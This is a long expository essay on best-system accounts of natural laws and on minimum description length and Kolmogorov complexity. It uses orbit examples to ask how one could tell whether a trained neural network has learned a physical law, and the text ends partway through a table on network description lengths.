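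Lewis's remedy was to restrict the vocabulary. He held that some properties are perfectly natural, meaning that they mark the real divisions in the world. Mass, charge and spin are likely examples. Every competing system may use only predicates for natural properties, which excludes F and presumably "schmass", the mass that halves at time T. Lewis did not define naturalness, but he thought philosophers should accept the notion anyway because they needed it for so many purposes.

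Van Fraassen objected that, on this view, the laws might not be what scientists are looking for. Suppose physicists have a system that uses only natural properties, and a newcomer proposes one that is simpler and stronger but divides the world up differently. Physicists would be delighted, but on Lewis's account they would have moved away from the laws, and no experiment could reveal this. Sider replies that any realist has to accept that misleading evidence can lead good scientists to the wrong conclusion. He also argues that physicists are already looking for what Lewis called natural properties when they posit a new basic property such as spin.

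Loewer prefers to choose the language by the standards of physics. In his package deal account, each competitor pairs a language with a theory stated in it, and the pair that best meets those standards determines both the laws and the basic properties. He dismisses "everything is F" because nobody could extract any information from it that bears on a scientific question.

Sider argues that it is harder than this to keep such systems out. Given very weak assumptions about a respectable theory, logic shows that its predicates can be reinterpreted so that its sentences are true in the actual world and in no other. The reinterpreted theory is exactly as simple as the original, because its wording is the same, and it is as strong as possible. Loewer could count toward strength only what a theory implies about planets, projectiles and other visible things. But a theory of particles implies nothing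 about planets without bridge laws to connect the two, and anyone free to choose the bridge laws can put all the facts about planets into them. Researchers who use probes face a similar danger. If they may use any map to read a force off a network's activations, the map can perform the computation that they credit to the network.

A more radical response is to give up the idea that there is one correct vocabulary. Callender and Cohen (2010), in *Special Sciences, Conspiracy and the Better Best System Account of Lawhood*, start from ecology, where Malthus's law states that a population grows as

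P(t) = P₀eʳᵗ

with P₀ the initial population and r the growth rate. Translated into the language of particles, a sentence about rabbits would be monstrously long, so Malthus's law has no chance in Lewis's competition. Callender and Cohen propose a separate competition for each science, in that science's own terms. Laws are then always laws relative to a set of kinds. Sider thinks the price is too high. What would have happened if something had been otherwise depends on the laws, and what causes what probably does too, so these would become relative as well. Since even being a chair has something to do with causes, hardly anything would escape.

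A rule's simplicity depends on the vocabulary used to state it, but this causes little difficulty in judging networks. A researcher can report that a network follows a short rule in a stated vocabulary without deciding whether that vocabulary reflects the structure of nature. The researcher's choice of coordinates and symbols does affect which formula a search finds. With the Sun at the origin, a planet's acceleration is a single term, GM/r² towards the centre. With the Earth at the origin, Mars sometimes appears to stop and move backwards, and the formula needs another term for the Earth's own acceleration. Similarly, a search that allows powers will find 1/r² quickly, while one that allows only sums of sines will need a long series.

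Wheeler (2016), in *Simplicity, Language-Dependency and the Best System Account of Laws*, hopes to do better by treating simplicity as compression, measured in bits. A theorem limits how much the choice of language can change this measure.

### Whether physicists make this trade

Lewis claimed to take his standards from science, but John Roberts doubts that scientists weigh simplicity against strength when choosing among sets of true statements. They do weigh simplicity against closeness of fit when they draw a curve through scattered data, but they do this to find out which curve is true. In Lewis's competition, every candidate is already true. An astronomer who knows both Newton's law and the mass of Jupiter has no reason to drop either to make her beliefs more compact. James Woodward and Ned Hall have similar doubts, and add that Lewis's scoring would count the wrong statements as laws.

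In *Toward a Best Predictive System Account of Laws of Nature*, Dorst thinks these complaints all arise because Lewis's best system is an efficient summary for someone who can see the whole universe at once, which physicists cannot do. Dorst imagines a stranger offering one of four pieces of information to a person lost in a maze: the number of left and right turns on the way out, or directions that depend on the far side of the maze, on the distance from its centre, or on what she can see from where she stands. Only the last would help her, even though the number of turns might be the most efficient short description of her route.

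Dorst replaces the balance of simplicity and strength with usefulness for prediction. Good principles specify in detail how a system will change, apply to many kinds of system and many starting conditions, and require only information that people can get, which is mostly about the present and about things nearby. Under Newton's law of gravitation, every mass in the universe pulls on every other, but the pull weakens with the square of the distance, so in practice one can ignore most of the universe. Quantum mechanics fits the preference for nearby information less well, since measurements on widely separated particles can be correlated in ways that no local theory allows. Dorst accepts this because the aims can conflict and it may be impossible to satisfy them all.

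Jaag and Loew, in *Making best systems best for us*, reach a similar view by considering creatures with limited memory, limited computing power and imprecise measurements. To predict what a rock on a desk will do, such a creature needs a few equations that work with a rough description of the rock. A complete list of truths would require no measurements, but the creature could not store or search it. Nor could it use a theory that takes the exact state of every particle as input, because it will never have that information. Building more information into the rules reduces how much the creature has to supply each time, and the best system keeps the total effort low.

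The toy programs show this exchange. The force program needs two past positions because its code already contains the Sun's mass. A version without the mass would need a third position to work out the acceleration and so the mass. In Dorst's terms, the force program is preferable to the ellipse program because of its wider range, since the same line of code handles a comet.

Bielińska (2026), in *Is the Best System Account of laws of nature really compatible with scientific practice?*, argues that neither Lewis nor his successors can accommodate laws as physicists write them, in equations. She lists eight problems. One is that the ideal gas law, pV = nRT, describes a gas of point-like particles that exert no forces on each other. No such gas exists, so she concludes that the law cannot belong to a summary of what exists. The Newtonian limit of Einstein's equations is only approximately true.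 No body is ever isolated, so she doubts that any body satisfies even F = ma exactly. The length of a law also depends on its notation. Gauss's law for electric fields takes a few symbols with the divergence operator and about three times as many with the derivatives written out, but the short version needs a definition of the operator, and the account doesn't determine whether to count that definition.

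Some of these objections are weaker than others. The one about isolation seems weak, because F stands for the total force, including friction, so a body with air resistance still obeys the equation. Lewis could treat the ideal gas law as he treats Newton's first law. The statement "any gas of point particles without forces between them obeys pV = nRT" is vacuously true because no such gases exist, and it follows from mechanics and statistics. The divergence operator needs only one definition, which soon saves more length than it adds because many equations use it.

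Approximation is a problem for Lewis's account, and it matters most for networks. Some philosophers have suggested that the best system may contain "lossy" laws, which hold only roughly, and Bielińska asks how much error such laws can have. If a force of 1 newton gives a 1-kilogram body an acceleration of 1.02 metres per second squared, does that still agree with F = ma, and what about 1.2? Lewis's account provides no answer. No trained network matches a formula to the last decimal, so every network would fail a strict standard, and a lenient standard would need some way to penalize errors.

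Bielińska concludes that anyone who wants an account of laws to match scientific practice should reject the best-system account, although one could keep Lewis's mosaic and look for another way to get laws from it. This conclusion depends on treating a single unsolved problem as fatal. Most of the eight problems may not pose much of a threat to Dorst's version, which never required the most compact list of truths.

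### Planets in a plane

The other seven planets orbit the Sun in the same direction as the Earth, and their orbital planes all lie within about seven degrees of the Earth's. If each plane were oriented at random, the chance of this would be about 1 in 10¹⁷, so one short sentence describing the pattern excludes nearly every possible arrangement. Tim Maudlin and Roberts argue that Lewis should count this pattern as a law, because it adds so much strength for so little complexity. But astronomers think it reflects how the solar system formed, from a rotating disc of gas and dust, and nobody supposes that planets have to share a plane.

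Hall gives an even more extreme example, in which a single number encodes the state of the universe at one instant. To construct it, we write the position, mass and charge of every particle at that instant as decimals and interleave the digits, so that 0.123 and 0.456 become 0.142536. If the laws of motion are deterministic in both directions of time, that number and the laws together imply everything that ever happens. The number has infinitely many digits, but the constants in accepted laws may too. If the system included this number, only the actual history would be physically possible.

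Lewis had already allowed particular facts into the best system if they improve its balance of simplicity and strength, but he counted only regularities as laws. Hall's number describes a single instant, so it is not a law. Jaag and Loew show why this restriction isn't enough. Suppose the system includes the fact that the total charge of the universe at some moment is Q. Charge is conserved, so the total charge is Q at every moment. That is a regularity and a theorem of the system, yet no physicist would call it a law.

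Dorst's version fares better. Hall divides a theory into a hypothesis about how things change and one about how they start. Physicists want the hypothesis about change to be as informative as possible and the one about the start to allow almost anything. This is puzzling if the aim is to summarise the one universe there is, but it makes sense if the aim is to have reusable rules. People meet many different systems in many different starting states, and a rule that works for only one starting state is useless for the others. The division isn't perfectly clean. Richard Feynman proposed, and some philosophers agree, that it is a law that the universe began in a state of low entropy, roughly a highly ordered one. But even that law would allow a huge range of beginnings.

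The same problem arises in training. Suppose a network receives noisy measurements of planets at radius 1, in units where a circular orbit has speed 1. In the training data the true speeds average 1, with a standard deviation of 0.05, because most of the orbits are nearly circular. The measurements of speed have an error of 0.1. The estimate with the smallest expected squared error is then

estimated speed = 0.2 × measured speed + 0.8 × 1

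A network that learns to make this correction reduces its typical error in speed from 0.1 to about 0.045. It has learned only how the orbits in its training data happen to be distributed, and nothing about gravity. Given a comet with a measured speed of 1.4, the network will estimate 1.08 and place the comet well short of its true position, even if it then applies the inverse-square law perfectly.

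This doesn't count as a defect if the standard is accuracy on similar orbits, because the correction helps there. Asking for the best summary of the training data doesn't expose it either, because "most orbits are nearly circular" is short and informative and belongs in any good summary. The test has to separate the rule for how a planet moves from the distribution of starting positions and speeds. This means keeping the force the same, drawing new starting conditions from a very different distribution, and checking whether the same short rule still describes what the network does.

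### Simplicity as evidence

Most physicists would agree that simple laws are more believable, but simplicity could be a reason to believe a law without being part of what makes it a law. In *The Simplicity of Physical Laws*, Chen (2022) defends simplicity as a guide to the laws that needs no deeper justification. He contrasts Lewis's account with one he developed with Sheldon Goldstein, in which the fundamental laws are basic facts that constrain what can happen. These laws may take any form, so they need not be simple.

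Chen thinks that Lewis's followers have no advantage here, even though their account makes the laws simple by definition. All the observations that people ever make will cover only a small part of the mosaic, and only coarsely. A second mosaic that differs from ours only in some remote region where nobody ever looks would fit all the evidence equally well, but its best system might be different. To infer anything about the laws, a follower of Lewis has to assume that the real mosaic has a simple summary, which is as much of an assumption as expecting the basic laws to be simple.

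Chen uses a physical example to show how much depends on the assumption. Ordinary electromagnetism posits charged particles and a field. A rival theory could posit only the particles and add an enormously complicated law that specifies the value the field would have had at each place and time. Particles would move exactly as before, so no observation counts against the rival theory, and the only objection to it is its complexity.

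Treating simplicity as evidence runs into a well-known logical problem. "Gravity falls off as 1/r²" implies "gravity falls off as some power of r", so the second statement must be at least as probable as the first, even though it is less simple because it leaves the power open. Chen avoids the problem by applying the simplicity principle to claims about what the laws are. "It is a law that gravity falls off as 1/r²" does not imply that the vaguer statement is itself a fundamental law, so one can coherently think the 1/r² statement is more likely to be a law.

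Lewis may still be right that simplicity is part of what a law is, but this removes one reason for thinking so, namely that his account makes the laws easier to know.

When judging a network, the two roles of simplicity lead to different conclusions about an enormous table that is correct in every case. If simplicity is part of what it takes to have the law, and the table itself is the system, the table doesn't have the law. If simplicity is only evidence, the table's size is a reason to doubt its unchecked entries, but only until someone has checked them all.

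A researcher who wrote the simulator already knows which law produced the orbits, but she still has to rely on simplicity to infer that a network whose outputs match 1/r² at a thousand radii also matches it in between. Physicists have successfully made the same kind of assumption about nature for centuries. The record for trained networks is much shorter and more mixed, so she has more reason to test other radii.

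## Laws as compressions of data: the trade-off measured in bits

Lewis gave no exact way to measure simplicity or strength, or to decide how much of one is worth giving up for the other. Sider calls the best-system account schematic until someone supplies these measures. Information theory offers a way to do this, which is to write both the theory and the data in binary and count the bits. Gregory Chaitin, in *The Halting Probability Omega*, treats a scientific theory as a computer program that outputs the data. He credits Leibniz with observing that there is always a theory as complicated as the facts it is meant to explain. Such a theory is useless, because a program explains its output only if it is much shorter than that output.

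Real measurements contain errors, so a good theory seldom outputs them exactly. A two-part code allows for this. Its length is

L(M) + L(D|M)

where L(M) is the number of bits needed to write down the model M, and L(D|M) is the number needed to write down the data D for someone who already has the model. The minimum description length (MDL) rule, which goes back to Jorma Rissanen's work in the 1970s, is to pick the model with the smallest total from a stated set of candidates. In the version that Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, set out, the second term is −log₂ P(D|M). An outcome to which the model gave a probability of 1/8 costs 3 bits, and one to which it gave 1/1,024 costs 10.

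The two terms of this sum reflect Lewis's two virtues, simplicity and strength. A simple model has a small L(M), and a strong model makes L(D|M) small by excluding most possible records. Both terms are measured in bits and count equally, so adding a bit to the model lowers the total only if it shortens the description of the data by more than one bit.

*Bayesian symbolic regression* (2025) gives a reason for this rate. If a model's probability before any data is 2 to the power −L(M), the total description length is minus the logarithm of the joint probability of model and data, so the model with the shortest description is the most probable given the data. A model whose description is ten bits shorter than another's is about 1,000 times more probable. But this assumes that longer models are less probable before any data, so it uses simplicity as evidence, much as Chen does, and doesn't settle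 whether simplicity is part of what a law is.

### One orbit, then five bodies

The bit counts in this example are illustrative, not taken from a published study. An astronomer records 1,000 positions of a planet over five revolutions. Each position has two coordinates, and each coordinate falls into one of 7,000 bins. Specifying a bin takes log₂ 7000 ≈ 12.77 bits, so a plain table of all 2,000 coordinates takes about 25,500 bits.

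Suppose the measurement errors have a standard deviation of one bin. Even with the true curve, these errors must still be recorded. If they are normally distributed, each takes ½ log₂(2πe), or about 2.05 bits, for a total of 4,100 bits. The ellipse program needs five numbers, for the orbit's size, elongation, direction, period and starting point. The force program also needs five, four for the initial position and velocity and one for the Sun's mass. At 20 bits per number, the five numbers take 100 bits in either program.

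The length of the program text is harder to estimate. In a terse programming language, the force program might take 700 bits and the ellipse program 900, because the ellipse program has to solve an equation to find how far along the curve the planet is. That brings the totals to 4,900 bits for the force law and 5,100 for the ellipse. The difference is small enough that a language with different built-in functions could easily give the ellipse the lower total.

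A crude rule that requires no astronomy achieves about 85% of the force law's saving. The rule predicts that the planet will repeat its last displacement, and the record lists how far off each prediction is. The predictions are typically wrong by three or four bins, and the whole record takes about 8,000 bits. Queloz and Beckmann (2026) make a similar point in *Why We Care About Understanding*. They compare a stenographer, who shortens Tycho Brahe's planetary records by abbreviating recurring terms, with Kepler, who shortened them by finding his laws. They conclude that compression is only the "shadow" of understanding. A large saving is therefore weak evidence of a law until one knows how much the rival descriptions save.

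The ellipse and the force law differ in how well they compress the data once the record includes other kinds of motion. Suppose each new body also has 1,000 recorded positions, on a grid scaled to its own motion. Encoding the errors takes 4,100 bits per body under either description, so the table below includes only the bits for program text and parameters.

| Body added | Ellipse and further rules (bits) | Force law (bits) |
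|---|---|---|
| First planet | 1,000 | 800 |
| The Earth | 80 | 80 |
| The Moon | 2,100 | 400 |
| A comet that never returns | 680 | 80 |
| A stone falling in a vacuum | 400 | 80 |
| Total | 4,260 | 1,440 |

Adding a second planet, the Earth, leaves the two programs tied, because the ellipse program can get the Earth's period from Kepler's third law and the force program can get its acceleration from the known solar mass. The Moon makes the biggest difference. The Sun's pull shifts it from a fixed ellipse by as much as 1.3 degrees, or about 77 bins. Recording such shifts as errors would take roughly 10,000 bits, so the ellipse program is shorter if it adds a few dozen correction terms, which take perhaps 2,000. The force program needs the Earth's mass and about 300 bits of text to add up the pulls of several bodies. The ellipse program also needs a new rule for the comet and another for the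 stone, while the force program needs only a starting state for each.

Encoding the data for the five bodies, errors included, takes about 24,800 bits with the ellipse and its additions and about 21,900 with the force law. The plain tables would take nearly 128,000.

### The shortest program of all

MDL compares a limited set of candidates. Dropping that limit gives Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program p that makes a universal computer U print the string x and stop:

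K(x) = min{|p| : U(p) = x}

A string of a million alternating zeros and ones has very low complexity. The results of a million coin tosses almost certainly have a complexity of about a million bits, since no program much shorter than the list of results can produce them.

No program can compute K(x) for every string. Running all programs in order of length until one prints x does not work, because some programs never stop and there is no general way to tell which. Cosma Shalizi's lecture slides *Randomness and Algorithmic Information* introduce the usual proof by contradiction. Suppose a program C of 10,000 bits could compute K. A slightly longer program could then go through all strings in order, apply C to each, and print the first with a complexity above a million bits. So a program of little more than 10,000 bits would print a string that no program of under a million bits can print.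 If C is longer, replacing the million with a large enough number gives the same contradiction.

Any program that prints x still gives an upper limit on K(x). Lower limits are much harder to establish. Chaitin proved that for any formal system there is a number L such that the system cannot prove that any specific string's complexity exceeds L. Finzi and colleagues note that L is often no more than a few thousand bits on typical machines. It may therefore be impossible to prove that the 21,900 bits for the five bodies are close to the minimum. *Methods and Techniques of Complex Systems Science* warns that file compressors do not solve the problem either. A compressor finds only the kinds of pattern its designers provided for, so it finds no pattern in the digits of π, although a short program can print them.

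### Laws as algorithms

Some philosophers and physicists identify laws with the rules that compress data. Wheeler (2019), in *Compressibility and the Algorithmic Theory of Laws*, defines a law of nature as an algorithm in the best possible compression of all of nature's data. The idea goes back to Ernst Mach, who thought of laws as economical descriptions that save people from recording every case. Paul Davies illustrated it with Newton's laws, which give the planets' positions at all times from their positions and velocities at one time. Wheeler argued in 2016 that, on this view, Newton's laws are more fundamental than Kepler's because they compress data about motion on Earth as well as in the sky.

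The algorithmic theory treats a law as a procedure instead of a true statement. This is convenient for judging networks because a network is also a procedure, so one can ask directly whether the two do the same thing.

However, the definition assumes that the best compression contains separate algorithms. Shalizi points out in his slides that a maximally compressed description is incompressible, so it would look like noise, and no part of it has to correspond to the law of gravitation. A two-part code is divided because someone wrote the model and the data separately.

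Wheeler also has to account for laws that are not quite true. David Braddon-Mitchell proposed in 2001 that the best system could give up some accuracy if it became much simpler or covered much more in return. He called the results "lossy laws", after the lossy compression that makes a JPEG photograph small by discarding detail. Wheeler (2017), in *Humeanism and Exceptions in the Fundamental Laws of Physics*, thinks the proposal suits algorithms better than it suits Lewis's axioms. The formula for a pendulum's period,

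T = 2π√(l/g)

with l its length and g the acceleration due to gravity, is exact for no real pendulum, because of friction, air resistance and the width of the swing. Wheeler compares the discrepancies to the visible blocks in an over-compressed photograph.

Scientists then decide how much error a lossy law may have, choosing a short formula for teaching and a longer one for precise work. This describes their practice fairly, but it makes lossy laws depend on someone's purpose. A two-part code avoids this by recording the errors and adding the bits they take to the length of the law. Bielińska's question was whether accelerations of 1.02 and 1.2 agree with a predicted value of 1. If measurements are to the nearest 0.01, deviations of up to 0.02 either way have five possible values and take at most 2.3 bits each. Deviations of up to 0.2 have 41 possible values and take up to 5.4 bits each.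 Neither refutes the law, but a more accurate rival beats it once the rival saves more bits on errors than its extra length adds.

The bit count above also helps with a dilemma that Wheeler takes from Sheldon Smith. The law of gravitation alone specifies a force but not how anything moves. Adding a list of the bodies present gives an equation of motion, but every possible system has its own equation, and they can't all be laws. Wheeler favours the equation for the minimal system, two bodies with no other forces. The bit count reduces the need to choose, because it includes the text of the force law once and treats the lists of bodies as data.

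### A different language for the same facts

Kolmogorov complexity depends on the computer, or equally on the programming language, but only up to a point. The invariance theorem states that for any two universal computers there is a constant c such that

|K₁(x) − K₂(x)| ≤ c

for every string x. The reason is simple. Anyone with a program for the first computer can run it on the second by putting a translator in front of it, and the translator's length doesn't depend on x. As the data grow, c becomes a negligible fraction of the total.

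This does not settle Lewis's problem with vocabulary, because, as Wheeler concedes, c can be as large as one likes. It is large, for example, for the language with a one-letter command that plays back the recorded orbits. *Randomness and Algorithmic Information* notes that such a command shortens only the program for the chosen string and makes other programs longer. But if that string is the complete record of a finite universe, there is no other string to compress, and the language is in effect Lewis's language with the predicate F.

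Choosing between two laws depends on the difference in their lengths, so c has to be small compared with that difference, not with the total. The ellipse and the force law differ by 200 bits on one planet and by about 2,800 on the five bodies. A translator between two programming languages could easily be longer than these differences, and longer than the 700-bit text of the force law itself. Recording the same five bodies for another century wouldn't help, as long as both descriptions continued to fit equally well. The same is true of law B, under which gravity halves at time T. Before T it fits as well as the usual law, and whether its text is longer depends on whether the language has a word for "schmass". The theorem is useful only when one candidate fits worse. An ellipse for the Moon without correction terms loses about 10,000 bits for every thousand positions, which eventually exceeds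 any constant.

Wheeler therefore supplements the theorem with a way to compare the theories of two scientists, A and B, who use different languages. A should compare the length of her own theory with the combined length of B's theory and a translator from B's language into hers, both as descriptions of the data she cares about. If B's theory is shorter even with the translator, A has to prefer it by her own standards. Wheeler says this excludes "everything is F" because nobody can construct the translator. For recorded orbits, somebody could construct it, but it would have to contain the whole table, so the total would be nearly 128,000 bits, against 21,900 for the force law.

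This seems right as advice to a physicist who already has a reasonable language. It doesn't show that her language is better, because someone who grew up with F could apply the same test and keep the one-line theory. The test also favours whichever language one starts with. An astronomer whose language has ellipses built in would not switch for one planet, and with all five bodies she would switch only if the translator took less than about 2,800 bits. When testing a network, it is sensible to fix the language before looking at the results and to distrust any verdict that depends on a few hundred bits.

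### Can data be compressed at all?

McAllister (2003), in *Algorithmic randomness in empirical data*, rejects the assumption that laws compress empirical data. He argues that measurements are incompressible because every data point depends partly on disturbances that follow no pattern, such as friction, vibration and the habits of the observer. What people usually call data has already been cleaned of much of this disturbance. Kepler's first law never reproduced the raw observations, and Johann Balmer's formula for the wavelengths of hydrogen light matched his data closely but not exactly, to about one part in 40,000.

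McAllister also claimed that raw data pass statistical tests for randomness, but he acknowledged an exception. In many collections of measurements, the first digit is 1 about 30% of the time and 9 less than 5% of the time. A code that gives common digits shorter symbols saves about 0.3 bits per first digit. He argued that apparent correlations can depend on the choice of zero point. Readings of 999, 1,000 and 1,001 look closely related, but with a different zero point they become −1, 0 and 1, and the relation seems to vanish. This argument works against him, because one can state the new zero point once and then write every reading with fewer digits.

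Charles Twardy, Steve Gardner and David Dowe answered in 2005 with examples from minimum message length, a method closely related to MDL that Chris Wallace and David Boulton introduced in the 1960s. Wheeler describes the method as fitting a curve and then recording each point's distance from it, typically as a small whole number. Researchers have used it to compress real data in dozens of papers or more, on subjects from protein structure to wildfires.

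McAllister (2005) objected in his rejoinder, *Algorithmic Compression of Empirical Data*, that the method still sends one number for each original data point. If the universe contains infinitely much data, the compressed message is also infinite, so nothing has become shorter. He also called the method "enumerative" rather than algorithmic compression. Wheeler replies that the universe may be finite, and that his definition of a law sets no limit on how much unstructured data the algorithms need. Counting bits per data point gives a stronger answer to the point about infinity. The force law reduces the number of bits needed for each coordinate from 12.8 to little more than 2, however long the record is.

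In the orbit example, both sides are partly right. The 4,100 bits of measurement error are as random as McAllister says, and no law will shorten them. But the data as a whole are compressible, because a string is incompressible only if no program much shorter than the string can print it, and here 4,900 bits replace 25,500. McAllister's view that a law picks out a pattern which the data show with a certain amount of noise describes the two-part code well.

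Noise makes the compression ratio, a popular measure, misleading. Suppose the astronomer records 20 more binary digits for every coordinate, all far below the accuracy of the telescope. The table grows to 65,500 bits, and the description of the data that uses the force law grows to 44,900. The saving is still 20,600 bits, but the compression ratio falls from 5.2 to 1.5.

Mao and Zou (2026), in *Minimum Description Length Unsupervisedly Separates Law-Grade from Statistical-Grade Knowledge*, use such a ratio to sort 252 formulas collected by an automated system, which searches public measurements for formulas and keeps those that predict held-out data. For each formula, they divided the length of the data without the formula by the length with it. They had labelled all eight formulas with a ratio above 1.5 beforehand as known laws or exact identities. The ratio was 1.0 or less for 216 formulas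 (86%), which they conclude are merely statistical.

The ranking is striking, but it comes from one collection in which a single template accounts for 170 entries. The ratio measures how close a formula comes to being exact, relative to the precision of the recorded data. Mao and Zou record each quantity to a millionth of its standard deviation, which takes about 22 bits per measurement. A formula that explains 90% of the variance saves 1.66 bits per measurement, so its ratio is 1.06, and they describe such formulas as compressing almost nothing. Over 1,000 measurements, however, the formula saves about 1,660 bits, which is overwhelming evidence of a real regularity. Mao and Zou acknowledge that a law would look statistical if the observations were noisy enough. In their results, the law relating a planet's speed to its distance from the Sun has a ratio of 4.62 for Mercury and 1.31 for the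 Earth.

### Regular and random content

Total description length is a poor measure of how much there is to understand in something. Murray Gell-Mann, who thought of theories as compressed accounts of nature, noticed that by this measure the output of monkeys at typewriters is more complex than Shakespeare, because English has patterns that shorten its description. He proposed measuring only the length of a concise description of a thing's regularities. He called this its effective complexity, and it is near zero for the monkeys' text, which has almost no regularities.

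A related quantity, sophistication, has an exact definition. It is the smallest K(S) among all sets S of which the string x is a typical member, where "typical" means that picking x out of S takes nearly log₂|S| bits:

K(x|S) > log₂|S| − c

For the single planet, S could be the set of all records that stay within ordinary measurement error of its orbit. Describing S takes about 800 bits, and picking out the actual record from S takes 4,100. Only the 800 bits describe anything that could be called structure.

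Even those 800 bits contain more than a law, because 100 of them give the planet's starting state and the Sun's mass. Manin (2013), in *Kolmogorov complexity as a hidden factor of scientific discourse*, thinks that basic theories since Ptolemy have always split into a short part, the laws, and a part of indefinitely large complexity, the initial conditions. A code for one orbit need not separate them. In a joint code for many bodies, the law's text appears once while each body needs its own starting state, so the shared text is a natural candidate for the law, though it would also include shared accidents such as the planets' common plane. Gell-Mann thought that human interest largely determines which regularities people choose to compress.

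What counts as random also depends on how much computing the observer can do. Finzi and colleagues point out that a good pseudorandom generator is a short program whose output looks like noise to anyone without the key. They therefore consider only programs that finish within a time limit, and choose the one with the smallest two-part code. They call the length of that program epiplexity and treat the remaining bits as random for an observer with that much time. Under such a limit, Kepler's description can be the one chosen even where Newton's is shorter. To place a planet a million revolutions ahead, the ellipse program does one brief calculation, whereas the force program must step through every revolution. A network with a fixed amount of computation per prediction could therefore do better with something like an ellipse.

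### Short laws with long histories

Chibbaro and Vulpiani (2017), in *Compressibility, laws of nature, initial conditions and complexity*, think it naive to equate knowing a law with being able to compress data. Their main example is a very simple chaotic rule, which doubles a number between 0 and 1 and drops the whole part:

xₜ₊₁ = 2xₜ mod 1

In binary, the rule moves every digit one place to the left and deletes the digit before the point. It turns 0.11010… into 0.1010…, then 0.010…. Each step reveals one more digit of the starting number, so reproducing 1,000 steps to ten binary digits requires about 1,010 digits of that number. For almost every starting number those digits have no pattern, since fewer than one binary string in a thousand can be shortened by as much as ten bits. The description of the system's history therefore grows with every step, even though the law fits on one line.

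The law still compresses the data. Listing the 1,000 values separately would take 10,000 bits, and the rule saves about nine-tenths of them. But because of chaos, the description grows by one bit per step. For a planet on a regular orbit, doubling the length of the recording requires only about one more binary digit in the period, not counting the bits needed to record measurement errors. Three bodies that attract each other usually move chaotically, so even Newton's laws can't give a fixed-length description of most many-body histories.

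In the simpler case of refraction, if a physicist chooses the angles of incoming light rays at random, no law will compress the list of those angles, but given that list, Snell's law yields all the outgoing angles. Chibbaro and Vulpiani accept that this counts as compression. Similarly, a network that receives positions and returns accelerations does not have to predict the positions, so the appropriate measure is the number of bits needed to describe the outputs given the inputs.

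Chibbaro and Vulpiani's doubts apply most strongly to turbulence. The Navier–Stokes equations, which govern the flow of fluids, fit on one line. Nobody can use them to reproduce a long turbulent flow in detail, because its starting state can't be measured accurately enough. Physicists still accept the equations because they give correct short-term forecasts, long-term averages and statistical patterns. A test that measured only how well the equations compress a long record of one flow would underrate them.

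A short law can also be very hard to find from data alone. Predicting without a law, as the table program does, requires a record that contains an earlier state close to the present one. Chibbaro and Vulpiani estimate that even moderate accuracy takes about 100 to the power D observations, where D is the number of dimensions in which the system moves, so a system with six dimensions would need about a trillion.

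## Measuring the description length of a trained network

The force program in the orbit example takes about 700 bits. Writing out all the weights of a network that makes similar predictions takes over two million times as many, although most of those bits may have nothing to do with planets. Researchers have found better ways to count the bits in a network, but none directly gives the length of the law the network has learned.

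### Counting every weight

Vafa and colleagues trained a network with 109 million parameters on 20 billion tokens, nearly all of them coordinates rounded to one of 7,000 bins. The following calculation uses their figures but is not theirs. At 16 bits per parameter, the weights take about 1.7 billion bits. At log₂ 7000 ≈ 12.8 bits per token, the raw data take about 255 billion bits. The weights take less than 1% as many bits as the data, so even with this inefficient encoding of the weights, the network could compress the data enormously.

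Compression is therefore too weak a test of whether the network has learned a law. Cruder rules can compress orbits too, as in the single-planet example. The size of the weights relative to the raw data also depends on how long the simulator ran. With ten times as many orbits, the same weights would be less than 0.1% of the size of the data.

A program that applies Newton's law needs each solar system's starting state and masses. If twenty numbers of 20 bits each are enough for a typical system, the 10 million systems in the training data take about 4 billion bits, and the text of the law adds almost nothing. A network could compress the data tenfold and still use six times as many bits as this program.

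The weights are only the model's part of a two-part code. The number of bits for the data given the model must be calculated from the network's cross-entropy, which is the average of −log₂ p, where p is the probability that the network gave to the bin that actually came next. Cross-entropy can't be calculated from an accuracy score. Vafa and colleagues report an R² above 0.9999, which means that the predicted positions are very close to the true ones. But two networks can make identical best guesses, always ranking the correct bin highest, while one gives it a probability of 0.99 and the other gives it 0.2. Encoding the whole record would take about 0.3 billion bits with the first network and 46 billion with the second.

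A network trained to minimise squared error predicts a position without probabilities, so one has to assume a distribution of errors before counting bits. Vafa and colleagues tried this, but found that dividing positions into bins and training with cross-entropy worked better.

### Weights that need few digits

With less data, the naive count gives the opposite result. In *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models*, Blier and Ollivier (2018) measured how many bits it takes to send the labels for two sets of images to someone who already has the images. One set contained 60,000 handwritten digits and the other 50,000 small photographs, each with ten possible labels. Listing the labels for the photographs takes 166,000 bits, while the weights of a good network for the task, at 32 bits each, take more than 428 million.

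Most of those digits are unnecessary, because a network usually works just as well if its weights change slightly. Geoffrey Hinton and Drew van Camp used this fact in 1993. In their method, the sender specifies a range of acceptable values for each weight instead of an exact value. The total length is

KL(β‖α) + average over β of −log₂ p(labels | inputs, weights)

Here α is a distribution of weights that sender and receiver agree on in advance, β is the distribution of acceptable values after training, and KL(β‖α) is the number of bits needed to get from α to β. If α is a bell curve around zero with a standard deviation of 0.05, a weight of 0.05 that has to be right to within about 0.005 takes 3.3 bits, while a weight that the data don't constrain at all takes none.

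The count is this low because of what Hinton and van Camp called "bits back". The sender has to pick a particular value from the acceptable range, and can use that choice to carry part of another message. The receiver recovers the other message, so the bits used to pick the value are subtracted from the count.

Blier and Ollivier used this method to compare real labels with random ones. Ordinary training can make a network memorise random labels perfectly. With the noisy-weight code, however, the description length of random labels settled at the number of bits needed to list them, and the weights contained no information. No other code could do much better, since random data are almost never compressible. A network can therefore recall its training data perfectly without compressing them, which is a point in favour of measuring description length rather than training accuracy.

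The noisy-weight code compressed the real photograph labels less than one might expect, from 166,000 bits to 89,000. The network that achieved this classified fewer than 70% of new photographs correctly, compared with 93% for good networks of the time. Blier and Ollivier could not explain why a method designed to minimise description length does so poorly at it.

### Coding the data without sending the weights

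Prequential coding avoids sending the weights at all. The sender and receiver start with identical untrained networks and agree on a training procedure, including its random choices. The sender encodes the first label with the untrained network's probabilities. Both then train on that label, use the updated network for the next one, and continue in this way. The total is the sum of the surprises:

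L_preq = Σᵢ −log₂ p(yᵢ | xᵢ, θᵢ₋₁)

where θᵢ₋₁ stands for the weights after training on the first i − 1 examples. If the network gives the first three correct labels probabilities of 1/8, 1/2 and 7/8, they cost 3, 1 and 0.19 bits. In practice, researchers retrain after each block of examples instead of after each one. At the end the receiver has the labels and also the trained network, although nobody sent a single weight.

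Blier and Ollivier's comparison gave much better results. The figures below are in thousands of bits, and those for the weights exclude the additional bits needed to encode the labels.

| Code | Handwritten digits | Photographs |
|---|---|---|
| List of labels | 199 | 166 |
| Weights at 32 bits each | over 8,600 | over 428,000 |
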